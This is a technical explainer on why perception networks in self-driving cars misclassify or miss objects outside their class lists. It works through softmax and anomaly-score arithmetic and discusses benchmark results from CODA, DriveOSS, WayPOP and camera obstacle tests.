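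The label can change because the detector scores each image separately and applies a sharp threshold to the scores. The table shows invented scores for a rolling skateboard in four consecutive images, with a threshold of 0.3.

| Image | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle | Animal | Background | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.30 | pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.33 | nothing |
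| 3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | cyclist |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.33 | pedestrian |

No score changes by more than 0.11 between images, but the detector's report changes every time. In the fourth image it reports a pedestrian even though "background" has the highest score. Real detectors do this too. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues explain in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020) that detectors with a background class compare each of the other classes' scores with the threshold separately, because the background score is often the highest even for familiar objects.

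A distant pedestrian can also appear in some of the classifier's reports and not in others, so a changing label doesn't prove that an object is unfamiliar. There is little evidence on how often the labels of unfamiliar objects change. *WayPOP* (2026), a benchmark for following such objects through real driving recordings, notes that researchers mostly test modern tracking methods on closed sets of object categories. The labels in the Tempe crash changed repeatedly, and a later section examines what the car's software did with them.

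### Why softmax has no answer for "none of these"

Suppose a detector has four classes and no background class, and the skateboard gets the logits in the first row.

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Logit plus 8 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Probability | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Adding 8 to every logit multiplies each e^(logit) by e^8, or about 2,981. The sum that softmax divides by grows by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If the low logits in the first row indicated that the object resembled none of the classes, the probabilities don't reflect that.

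Because the probabilities add up to one, the highest of the four can never be below 0.25, even for a picture of static.

Applying a sigmoid to each class's logit separately preserves the overall level of the logits. A pedestrian logit of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a logit of 10 gives 0.99995 and a logit of −6 gives 0.002, so all four class scores can be low at once. But the network still has to produce low logits for the skateboard, and it has been trained to do so only for things in the training images. Dhamija and colleagues sort detectors into four designs by how they reject regions without a known object, and all four designs have trouble with unfamiliar objects.

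| Design | Example | How it rejects a region | Difficulty with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the classes only | OverFeat, an early detector | it has no means of doing so | every region gets a class |
| Softmax with a background class | Faster R-CNN | the class scores are low | the background examples can't cover every kind of object |
| A separate score for each class | RetinaNet | all the scores are low | a new object can still score high for one class |
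| A score for "contains an object", then the classes | early versions of YOLO | the object score is low | the object score is often high for new objects too |

Lidar has the same problem if a network has to name what the laser pulses hit. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner note in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that several well-known lidar networks also work on a closed set of classes. In the lidar benchmark *DriveOSS* (2026), methods first give each point one of 19 known classes, then move it to an outlier class if a separate anomaly score is high enough. The next section covers these scores.

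### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network eventually becomes more confident as objects become less like its training images.

The proof concerns networks whose layers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with straight edges. Within each region, every logit changes at a constant rate as the input changes.

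Now multiply every number in an input by a factor α and keep increasing α. The input moves outwards in a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit rises or falls at its own constant rate. Suppose the pedestrian logit gains 0.2 on its closest rival each time α rises by 1. Ignoring the other classes and any head start, the confidence is:

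confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.2α))

The classifier's confidence is 0.55 for α = 1, 0.88 for α = 10 and 0.99995 for α = 50. Dividing the logits by a temperature delays this rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

The theorem requires that no two classes have logits that change identically within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every starting input. The proof covers networks with convolutions, ReLU and ordinary pooling, but not attention, which DETR uses. Most importantly, α must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as the researchers point out. A photograph of a skateboard on asphalt has pixel values no more extreme than those of any other street scene, so the theorem doesn't explain why a detector might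 call the skateboard a cyclist.

Their experiments are more relevant to a car, although they used small images and classifiers that did not draw boxes around objects. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new images of those classes, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.74 on pictures of classrooms. If the network had given its ten classes equal probability, its confidence would have been 0.10. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to separate them from familiar ones. A cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

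### Tests on objects outside the class list

Ordinary benchmarks show little about this problem because they count a false alarm on an unfamiliar object the same as one on a patch of texture. Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first test protocol to separate the two. They used detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs labelled with 20 classes, none of them for elephants. The paper opens with an elephant example, in which Faster R-CNN reports a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, while RetinaNet reports a cow with 0.77.

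In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 real road scenes from three driving datasets. (This is a different team from the one that compared children and adults.) The scenes contained 5,937 objects that were blocking or about to block the car's path. More than 90% of these objects belonged to classes that driving datasets usually leave out, such as dogs, strollers and traffic cones.

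The best detector was a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. Its recall on CODA, averaged over ten overlap (IoU) thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's own validation images. At the loosest threshold, 0.5, it found 23% of the CODA objects, even though the count ignored class names, so that a dog labelled as a car still counted as found.

Faster R-CNN's region proposals, which have no class names, did no better, covering only 20% of the objects at the same overlap. The detector therefore missed most of the objects before it classified anything. CODA also tested ORE, a detector designed to report unfamiliar objects as "unknown", but it found under 8% of the objects outside its class list.

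CODA's selection method probably exaggerates how often detectors report nothing. For about 70% of the scenes, the researchers grouped lidar points into possible objects, then used an existing detector to remove any it recognised as a common class. This removed ordinary cars, as intended, but would also have removed a dog that the detector mistook for a pedestrian. Most of the remaining objects are traffic cones and barriers. A developer could easily have foreseen these and added them to the class list, unlike a ladder in the middle of a lane.

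In newer tests, detectors also missed many unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used test that runs detectors on photographs meant to contain none of the classes they were trained on. Two versions of Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K reported nothing in 40–59% of the images. Earlier studies had scored only the boxes that detectors reported, so missed objects didn't lower the scores. In one image, the detector mistakenly reported a car and missed the camels. Some of the photographs also contained people, a class the detectors had been trained on, so the share with no reports would probably have been higher if the images had contained only unfamiliar classes.

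Montoya and colleagues then removed the images with familiar classes and sorted many of the others by how closely their objects resembled the training classes. For a detector trained on dogs, for example, a fox was a similar object. The detectors more often misclassified similar objects as one of their training classes and mostly did not detect dissimilar ones. After the researchers added methods for flagging unfamiliar objects, the detectors correctly flagged about 14% of the most similar objects and 3–9% of the least similar.

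That comparison is not entirely fair, because the most similar objects came from tests of detectors trained on PASCAL VOC and the least similar from tests of detectors trained on BDD100K. But the VOC detectors, taken alone, also did worse on dissimilar objects. The photographs are not road scenes, so the percentages don't transfer to a car. If the pattern holds on roads, a detector with a class for dogs would probably misname a fox and ignore a ladder.

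In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) help explain why detectors ignore so many unfamiliar objects. They ran Deformable DETR, a faster-training version of DETR, on 890 everyday photographs and labelled 1,853 objects outside its 80 classes. They then measured the distance between the confidence scores for background and those for familiar and unfamiliar objects, where zero means that two sets of scores have the same distribution. The distance from background was 0.53 for familiar objects but only 0.13 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold high enough to remove the background will therefore remove many unfamiliar objects too.

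They also compared five methods built to find unfamiliar objects. Their own method did best, with a recall of 39.2% for such objects, averaged over strict and loose overlap requirements. The methods gave unfamiliar objects a known class between 308 and 4,131 times each. The higher figure is more than twice the number of unfamiliar objects in the photographs, so it must include several boxes on the same object and can't be used as a share of objects misnamed.

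### Whether an "other" class would help

Developers can add an "other" class, similar to the debris class in nuScenes, and train it on objects the remaining classes leave out, but the classifier may still not assign an unfamiliar object to it. The class's logit measures how much an object resembles the training examples labelled "other", and it doesn't automatically rise when the remaining logits are low.

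Suppose a developer adds "other" to the four-class detector and trains it on branches, rubbish bags and cardboard boxes. A ladder shares few features with these, so its logit for "other" is only 0.5, while its logits for the original four classes remain 2, 1, 0 and 1.5. The probability of "other" is then about 0.10, and "pedestrian" still has the highest probability, at 0.43.

More examples would help with ladders, but no collection can include everything that might fall off a lorry. Dhamija and colleagues object to the background class for the same reason. Because the number of possible object classes is unlimited, they call it unrealistic to expect a network to reject objects that were not in its training data.

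Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes when shown random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the stronger version of this training cut average confidence on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without reducing accuracy on the network's own classes. But confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but contains the photographs most like those in CIFAR-10.

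Other researchers use more realistic examples. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, describe methods that paste objects from everyday photographs into street scenes and train the network to treat them as unfamiliar, sometimes as a separate class. These stand-ins can help a great deal. The survey reports that on one set of road obstacles, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, a method called RbA wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary pixels without stand-ins and 0.08% with them.

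On a second set of obstacles, however, RbA with stand-ins wrongly flagged 22.6% of the ordinary pixels. The survey has no result for RbA without stand-ins on that set, so the stand-ins may still have helped. The first set contains only 31 different obstacles, and the second contains only seven categories of obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues warn that networks may overfit to the stand-ins, and they found little research on how to choose stand-ins.

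An "other" class is still useful for objects that developers can foresee, such as cones, branches and lost tyres. In CODA, detectors trained on BDD100K did best on unusual objects, and Li and colleagues attribute this to that dataset's longer list of classes. It is hard to know how far the "other" class extends beyond its training examples. A developer can measure this by leaving every ladder out of the training images and testing whether the detector reports ladders as "other", then repeating the test with other objects, such as tyres and mattresses. A random split would not work, because it would put ladders in both the training and test sets.

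### New kinds, new forms and familiar pairs

Some objects that look strange on a road belong to classes the classifier has learned. A person in a dinosaur costume is still a pedestrian, so the correct label is on the class list, and a detector that fails to detect that person has missed a familiar object. Shoeb and colleagues make the same distinction between rare members of a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, and objects from a class the network never learned. Dhamija and colleagues add that snow, rain or a distorted image can also make a familiar object look new.

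Whether an object counts as unfamiliar depends on the class list, and broad classes make the distinction less clear. If the list includes "animal", a deer has a correct label even if every animal in the training images was a dog. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) makes the problem more manageable in some of its tests by looking only for unknown members of a broad class, such as animals or vehicles.

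| On the road | Correct answer on a list of pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and animal | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | none | a new class, or a method that needs no class |
| Person in a dinosaur costume | pedestrian | more varied pedestrians in training |
| Overturned lorry | vehicle | vehicles in unusual positions |
| Deer, if training had only dogs | animal | more kinds of animal |
| Person pushing a bicycle | depends on the labelling rules | one rule, applied consistently |

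New forms of familiar classes are difficult to detect, but less so than new kinds of object. The RetinaNet that found 23% of all CODA objects found about 58% of the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles at the same overlap, even though it also had to classify these correctly. Many of these are in CODA because another detector failed to recognise them, so the RetinaNet would probably find more than 58% in a more typical sample of unusual people and vehicles.

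The network has seen plenty of people and bicycles, but a person pushing a bicycle may provide strong evidence for two classes in one box. Suppose the logits are 6 for pedestrian, 6 for cyclist and 0 for the other two classes. Softmax gives pedestrian and cyclist 0.50 each, so with a threshold of 0.7 the detector reports nothing, despite strong evidence that someone is there. An unfamiliar object with logits of −6, −6, −12 and −12 would get the same probabilities, because every logit is lower by the same amount. With sigmoids, pedestrian and cyclist would each score 0.998 for the person with the bicycle and 0.002 for the unfamiliar object.

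## Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

Softmax gave the person pushing a bicycle and the unfamiliar object the same probabilities, although each of the person's logits was 12 higher. An anomaly score is a number meant to be higher for objects that less closely resemble the training data, and some anomaly scores reflect the difference in logits. Researchers mostly test these scores on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar scan instead of drawing boxes. The formulas also work for a box detector because they need only its class outputs.

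### Scores from the logits

The simplest scores take a few operations on numbers the network has already computed. *DriveOSS* gives formulas for four of them:

maximum softmax score = 1 − largest probability

entropy = −sum of (probability × ln(probability))

maximum logit score = −largest logit

energy = −ln(sum of e^(logit))

The table applies them to two pairs of objects from the previous section. The first pair is the skateboard before and after adding 8 to every logit. The second is the person pushing a bicycle and the unfamiliar object with the same probabilities.

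| | Skateboard | Skateboard, logits plus 8 | Person pushing a bicycle | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maximum logit score | −2.0 | −10.0 | −6.0 | 6.0 |
| Energy | −2.75 | −10.75 | −6.70 | 5.30 |

The maximum softmax score is based on the idea that a network should be less confident about an object it can't classify. Entropy uses all the class probabilities. It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and reaches its maximum, ln(4) or about 1.39, when the four classes are equally likely. Neither score can distinguish between the objects within a pair, because both scores depend only on the probabilities.

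Energy uses the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. For the skateboard this is ln(15.6), or about 2.75, and adding 8 to every logit raises it to about 10.75. Energy therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

The maximum logit score also fixes a problem with similar classes. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of these methods, describes the problem. Suppose the classes are car, van, truck and pedestrian, and a delivery van gets logits of 8, 8, 8 and 0. Its highest probability is only 0.33, because three classes split nearly all the probability equally. A ladder with logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a highest probability of 0.71, so the maximum softmax score rates the van as more unfamiliar than the ladder. The largest logit is 8 for the van and 2 for the ladder, so the maximum logit score correctly rates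 the ladder as more unfamiliar.

Energy and the maximum logit score are closely related. The log-sum-exp equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the largest probability, which for the skateboard is 2.0 + 0.75 = 2.75. With four classes, the log-sum-exp and the largest logit can never differ by more than 1.39, so if one score fails badly on a network, the other probably will too.

Both scores depend on logits from different classes being comparable, which they may not be. If familiar vehicles usually get a top logit of around 12 and familiar pedestrians around 7, a top logit of 8 is low for a vehicle but normal for a pedestrian. A method called standardised max logits adjusts for this by subtracting the class's average from the top logit and dividing by the class's standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues reported that it gave fewer false alarms than maximum softmax on one camera test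 and more on another.

The fifth score, "rejected by all" or RbA, comes from networks such as Mask2Former, which propose regions of the image. Each region has a set of class probabilities, including one for "no object", and a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel for how firmly that pixel belongs to it. Shoeb and colleagues give the calculation for one pixel:

q for a class = sum over regions of (class probability × region's value at the pixel)

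RbA = −sum over classes of tanh(q)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so no single class can contribute more than 1. Suppose one region covers a pedestrian's pixel with a value of 0.9 and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95. Then q is 0.86 and RbA is about −0.69. If a region covers a ladder's pixel, also with a value of 0.9, but gives "no object" a probability of 0.85 and splits the rest among four classes, RbA is about −0.13. The score reaches its maximum of 0 when no class has any support.

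All five scores fail if the network strongly supports a wrong class. For example, they all rate a ladder with a vehicle logit of 10 as familiar. Sign conventions also differ between papers, which matters when combining their code. Zhao and colleagues write the softmax and logit scores without the minus sign, so higher values mean more familiar.

### Measuring a score

A developer flags every point whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Tests of anomaly scores usually report three measures.

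AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar point scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A random score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Below 50%, the ordinary point scores higher more often than not.

Average precision is calculated as it was for detectors, with the points sorted from most to least anomalous. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of unfamiliar points. If that share is 0.3%, a result of 10% can be far better than chance and still poor.

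The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of ordinary points that the system flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a scan has 100 unfamiliar points and 100,000 ordinary ones, and a threshold that flags 95 of the unfamiliar points also flags 1,000 of the ordinary ones. The false positive rate is only 1%, but just 95 of the 1,095 flagged points, or 9%, are unfamiliar. With a million ordinary points and the same rate, that share would drop to 0.9%. AUROC wouldn't change, because it ignores how many points of each kind there are. It can therefore make a detector look better than it is for driving, where ordinary points far outnumber unfamiliar ones.

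### Training with example outliers

Training a network on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects, as described in the previous section, is usually called outlier exposure. The training loss determines which anomaly score improves.

One common loss trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes. If a pasted skateboard gets the probabilities 0.47, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.29, the target for each is 0.25, and the gradients with respect to the logits are 0.22, −0.08, −0.19 and 0.04. These add up to zero, apart from rounding, so the update evens out the logits without directly lowering their overall level. This helps the maximum softmax score and entropy, but not necessarily energy. A loss that lowers the log-sum-exp has gradients equal to the probabilities, which are all positive, so it pushes every logit down.

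RbA can also be trained with pasted stand-in objects. In the *WayPOP* tests, researchers adjusted only the parts of the network that output classes and regions. Their loss penalised ordinary pixels that scored above −1.0 and pasted pixels that scored below −0.1, which pushes the two groups' scores apart. Another method, DenseHybrid, trains a separate output to recognise the stand-ins and combines it with an estimate of how common each pixel's features are in ordinary scenes.

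Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of outlier training on one camera network, using entropy as the score. On the LostAndFound test, described below, the false positive rate at 95% detection fell from 14.9% to 1.2%, and average precision rose from 36.9% to 85.4%. The training also lowered accuracy on the familiar classes by about 2 percentage points, from 83%. In separate experiments, this accuracy fell by 1.6 points with entropy training and 2.5 with RbA. They consider such losses highly undesirable because a car meets familiar objects far more often than unfamiliar ones.

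A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the original network and training a small extra module to find outliers. Zhao and colleagues describe one such method, Residual Pattern Learning, and note that the module's output can contradict the original network's. For example, the anomaly map may mark a region where the original network detects no separate object, and the planner then has to choose which output to use.

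### Scores from features

The features in a network's earlier layers can contain information that the class logits lose. A classic method records the average and spread of each class's features over the training images, then measures how far a new object is from the nearest class. If the features vary independently, the formula is:

distance² = sum of ((feature − class average) ÷ class standard deviation)²

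Suppose pedestrians average 4.0 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 1.0 on a second, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An object with features of 6.0 and 1.0 has a distance of 2. An object with features of 4.0 and 2.0 differs less from the averages but has a distance of 5, because pedestrians hardly ever vary that much on the second feature. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for features that vary together.

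The method needs statistics from the training data, which a carmaker that buys its perception software may not have. It also isn't reliably better than maximum softmax. In Zhao and colleagues' table, it wrongly flags 13.1% of ordinary pixels on one camera test, while maximum softmax wrongly flags 16.6%. On a harder test, it wrongly flags 87.0% and maximum softmax 72.0%.

Other methods use features to improve the logit scores. ReAct caps unusually high feature values before the network computes its logits, which reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs but can also lower accuracy on familiar ones. ViM measures how much of an input's features the main patterns in the training data don't explain, and adds that amount as an extra logit for "unfamiliar".

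PixOOD uses features from DINOv2, the network pre-trained on unlabelled images, and trains without outliers. It had the best average precision, 85.1%, of the published methods that Shoeb and colleagues compare on LostAndFound. Their own network, which was trained with outliers, scored almost the same. General-purpose features may help because DINOv2 wasn't trained to discard information about objects outside a list of driving classes.

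Reconstruction methods generate a version of the photograph without unfamiliar objects, for example by filling in plain road, and flag the places where the two differ. Shoeb and colleagues consider most of them too slow for a car because each image passes through several networks in turn.

### Learned objectness

A detector can't use an anomaly score for a region it has already discarded as background. Objectness is an estimate of whether a box contains any object, familiar or not. A detector that estimates it can report "unknown object" where objectness is high and confidence in every class is low.

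Zhang and colleagues built their method, NAN-SPOT, on an existing detector without retraining it. They start from a quantity called the Negative-Aware Norm (NAN), which they compute from the detector's last layer of features:

NAN = sum of the absolute feature values ÷ number of features above zero

Features of 4, 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0 have a norm of 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, while features of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 have a norm of 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.2. The norm is high when a few features respond strongly, which tends to happen when a box contains something with a definite shape. The norm separates unfamiliar objects from background better than confidence does, but it is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the edge of the image.

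NAN-SPOT therefore feeds the norm, the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the image edges into a small classifier, which can be a random forest or a small neural network. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 400 everyday photographs with labelled familiar and unfamiliar objects. On the scale from the previous section, unfamiliar objects were 0.13 away from background in confidence, 0.20 in the norm and 0.54 in the combined objectness.

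The norm improves NAN-SPOT less than the method's name suggests. NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of the unfamiliar objects with the norm and 37.4% without it. The second figure is about the same as the 37.6% found by PROB, an earlier method. When the confidence input was removed instead, NAN-SPOT found 34.7%. Most of the benefit probably comes from training on photographs where people had labelled unfamiliar objects. In practice, NAN-SPOT improves on PROB by giving fewer wrong names (308 compared with 1,855) and training in one or two minutes instead of 140 hours.

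Zhang and colleagues also ran the detector on road scenes from CODA, where it marked barriers as unknown. They judged those results only by eye, so it is still unclear how well the detector works on roads.

### Ladders and shopping carts in lidar scans

DriveOSS, released in October 2026, tests anomaly scores on real lidar data. Researchers in Ingolstadt and Los Angeles recorded 52 scenes with a 128-beam lidar and six cameras, at night and in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather.

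| | Scenes | Lidar frames | Unfamiliar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 2,240 | 0 |
| Validation, familiar objects only | 10 | 2,384 | 0 |
| Validation with unfamiliar objects | 17 | 4,278 | 366,288 |
| Test with unfamiliar objects | 16 | 3,759 | 1,156,460 |
| Total | 52 | 12,661 | 1,522,748 |

The class list has 19 entries, including cars, people, road and buildings. The researchers counted an object as unfamiliar if it belonged to none of these classes and was on the drivable surface or right next to it. They placed some objects on or beside the road themselves, such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts, backpacks and cardboard boxes, and came across others while driving. Flagging a permanent fixture away from the road, such as a bench or bus shelter, doesn't affect the score. This is a sensible definition for collision risk, although the listed examples are all inanimate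 and provide little information about animals or rolling balls.

Software drafted the labels for familiar classes, and people corrected them. The software had no class for unfamiliar objects, so annotators marked these by hand, and a second person checked each scene. The training and test routes don't overlap, so a network can't recognise a street from training and flag whatever is new in it.

An earlier lidar benchmark, STU (Spotting the Unexpected), contains only clear daytime scenes and records only whether each point is unfamiliar. DriveOSS also labels the familiar classes in the same scans, so researchers can use it to check how well a system still recognises cyclists once it starts rejecting points as unfamiliar.

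The researchers applied the five scores to five segmentation networks, none of which was trained on unfamiliar objects or stand-ins for them. The table gives the AUROC on the test scenes, in percent.

| Network | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former, lidar | 26.4 | 26.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 89.8 |
| LCPS, lidar | 78.8 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
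| Mask4Former3D, lidar | 79.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| LCPS, lidar and camera | 77.8 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 61.7 |
| Mask4Former3D, lidar and camera | 70.4 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 47.3 | 45.4 |

A softmax-based score was best for four of the five networks, and energy was not the best for any. Energy does keep more information, but this helps only if the overall level of the logits is lower for unfamiliar objects. That level may also vary with an object's distance, class or number of points, which could hide the difference.

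With P3Former, four of the scores did worse than chance (below 50%), which means the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar points than ordinary ones. The same four also did worse than chance on the validation scenes, so the problem wasn't specific to the test set.

LIDO, which computes its anomaly score from features, was the most balanced method. Its AUROC was 91.7%, but it flagged 32.7% of the ordinary points when it caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones, and its average precision was only 4.4%. Mask4Former3D with RbA had the highest average precision, 12.6%. However, it gave some unfamiliar points high scores and others scores as low as any ordinary point, so it could catch 95% of them only by flagging every point, a false positive rate of 100%.

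LIDO also had trouble with familiar objects. Its mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and annotated points averaged over the classes, was 58.4% on the validation scenes with only familiar objects and 41.0% on the familiar points of the test scenes. The second figure excludes unfamiliar points and involves no rejection, so the drop reflects new places and conditions. IoU fell from 73.9% to 15.0% for trucks but rose from 51.1% to 62.1% for people.

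Rejecting points lowered LIDO's mean IoU much further, to 23.0%. The researchers chose the threshold that 95% of unfamiliar points in the validation scenes scored above, then reassigned every test point above it to the unfamiliar class. IoU for cyclists dropped from 58.6% to 17.1%, probably because most of their correctly labelled points scored above the threshold, while IoU for buildings barely changed. A car that used this rule would often replace "cyclist" with "unknown", and its prediction software would lose the class it relies on to forecast the cyclist's path.

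Adding a camera gave no consistent benefit, but the comparison is weak because the combined networks used only the front view from the car's six cameras and had no image for objects at the side or behind. The results are also a poor guide to performance in separate weather conditions. Clear scenes contain 77% of the unfamiliar points in the test set, so a method could fail completely in rain without much effect on the totals.

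### The false alarms in one scan

The 3,759 test frames contain an average of 308 unfamiliar points each. Suppose a frame also has 100,000 ordinary points. At the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, LIDO's results imply:

true alarms = 0.95 × 308 ≈ 293 points

false alarms = 0.327 × 100,000 ≈ 32,700 points

share of flagged points that are unfamiliar = 293 ÷ 32,993 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flagged point in 100 would belong to an unfamiliar object. The assumption of 100,000 points per frame fits the published results. If a method flags every point, its IoU for unfamiliar objects equals their share of all points. Methods that flagged nearly everything scored about 0.3%, which implies about that many points per frame. LIDO did only slightly better at the threshold from the validation scenes. Its IoU for unfamiliar objects was 1.07%, with just over one flagged point in 100 belonging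 to an unfamiliar object.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3%, less than a hundredth of LIDO's, for half the flagged points to be correct.

This overstates the problem in one respect. A car doesn't need to flag 95% of the points on a ladder to avoid it, and 30 of 300 might be enough. A stricter threshold would remove many false alarms and might still flag some points on most objects. DriveOSS doesn't count whole objects, so its results can't show how many a stricter threshold would miss.

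### What later processing can recover

Software can discard many false alarms by checking where the flagged points are, whether they form an object and whether they persist across scans. DriveOSS tests single scans without any of these checks.

The first filter keeps only points on or just above the road. If 30% of ordinary points are in that area and LIDO flags them at its average rate, false alarms drop from 32,700 to 9,800, and about 3% of the remaining flags are correct. The real improvement could be smaller, because LIDO's errors seem concentrated near the ground. Rejecting points lowered its IoU from 56.5% to 38.8% for road, but only from 96.8% to 94.0% for buildings.

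Software can use height to filter flagged points by fitting a surface to the road and discarding points that lie flat on it, although a wide margin would also remove a wooden board or a skateboard. The DriveOSS researchers noticed fewer reflections from the road surface in rain, which would make the surface harder to fit. Shoeb and colleagues note that the map of the road often comes from a separate network, and if that network leaves a ladder-shaped hole in the road, a poorly designed filter will discard the ladder.

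Grouping neighbouring points works well when errors are scattered. Suppose a group of ten passes when at least nine of its points are flagged. If points are flagged independently, a group of ordinary points, each with a 32.7% chance of being flagged, passes about three times in 10,000. A group on an unfamiliar object, where each point has a 95% chance, passes 91% of the time. Errors on real objects aren't independent, though. A cyclist whose features look slightly unusual may have nearly every point flagged, and grouping then makes the false alarm look more convincing.

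S2M, a camera method, turns another method's anomaly map into boxes and uses a general segmentation network to outline the object in each box. On a test that scores the whole street, Zhao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.0% for S2M and 7.2% for Residual Pattern Learning, one of the methods it can build on. In the WayPOP tests, raising the minimum size of an RbA group from 100 to 200 pixels improved the results slightly, but raising it to 500 at the same threshold made them worse, presumably because large minimum sizes remove real objects that are small or far away.

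Tracking groups across scans removes false alarms that appear only briefly. Suppose a scan has 20 false groups. Fifteen come from random noise and have a 10% chance of reappearing in each later scan, while five come from oddly shaped kerbs and have a 90% chance. If the software requires a group to appear in three scans in a row, on average 15 × 0.1² = 0.15 of the noise groups and 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 of the kerb groups remain. Waiting for two more scans takes 0.2 seconds at ten scans a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres.

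Tracking also has to recognise that two detections are the same object, which is harder without a class. WayPOP inserts about 670 computer-generated objects into real Waymo recordings, and they appear in 21,300 images from five cameras. The best combination of methods scored 25.5 out of 100 for keeping track of which unfamiliar object was which across time and cameras. Even with perfect outlines, one of the best trackers scored only 61.6. All the inserted objects stand still, so a moving object, such as a rolling skateboard, might be harder to follow.

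### Why camera results look better

Published results for camera images can be hundreds of times better than LIDO's. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has an obstacle track, with 327 test images of objects on the road, including some taken at night or in snow, and an anomaly track, with 100 images of unfamiliar objects anywhere in the street. The version of LostAndFound that excludes familiar classes has 1,043 test images. The table gives false positive rates at 95% detection, in percent, from 2025 surveys by Shoeb and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues.

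| Method | Trained with outliers | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | no | 72.0 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| JSRNet, a reconstruction method | no | 43.9 | 28.9 | 6.6 |
| PixOOD | no | 54.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Maximised entropy | yes | 15.0 | 0.8 | 9.7 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The biggest difference from DriveOSS is which part of the image is scored. The obstacle track and LostAndFound score only the road, so a method can mistake trees and shop windows for unfamiliar objects without penalty. The anomaly track also scores the surroundings, and PixOOD's rate there is 54.3%, compared with 0.3% on the obstacle track. The images and objects also differ between the two tracks, so the scoring area may not explain the whole gap, but all five methods did worse on the anomaly track.

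Many of the best camera methods also trained with outliers, which DriveOSS didn't allow. The camera tests contain few kinds of object, and researchers have worked on them for years. Shoeb and colleagues consider these tests saturated. DriveOSS is new, and its researchers adapted most of the methods from other tasks.

Part of the advantage is real. A false positive rate of 0.08%, which Shoeb and colleagues list for RbA on the obstacle track, is small even in absolute terms. If the road fills a third of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, it amounts to about 550 wrong pixels, or a patch 24 pixels wide and 24 tall. (Zhao and colleagues list 0.50% for RbA on the same track, so even published tables disagree by a factor of six.)

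Counting objects gives a less impressive picture. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × objects found ÷ (2 × objects found + false alarms + misses)

RbA's average F1 on the obstacle track was only 57%, and the best method in either survey reached 78%. A few hundred wrong pixels among hundreds of thousands matter little, but they count as three false objects if they form three separate patches. These scores are also somewhat generous, because the benchmark ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels and uses the test labels to choose the threshold, while a car has to use one its developers chose beforehand.

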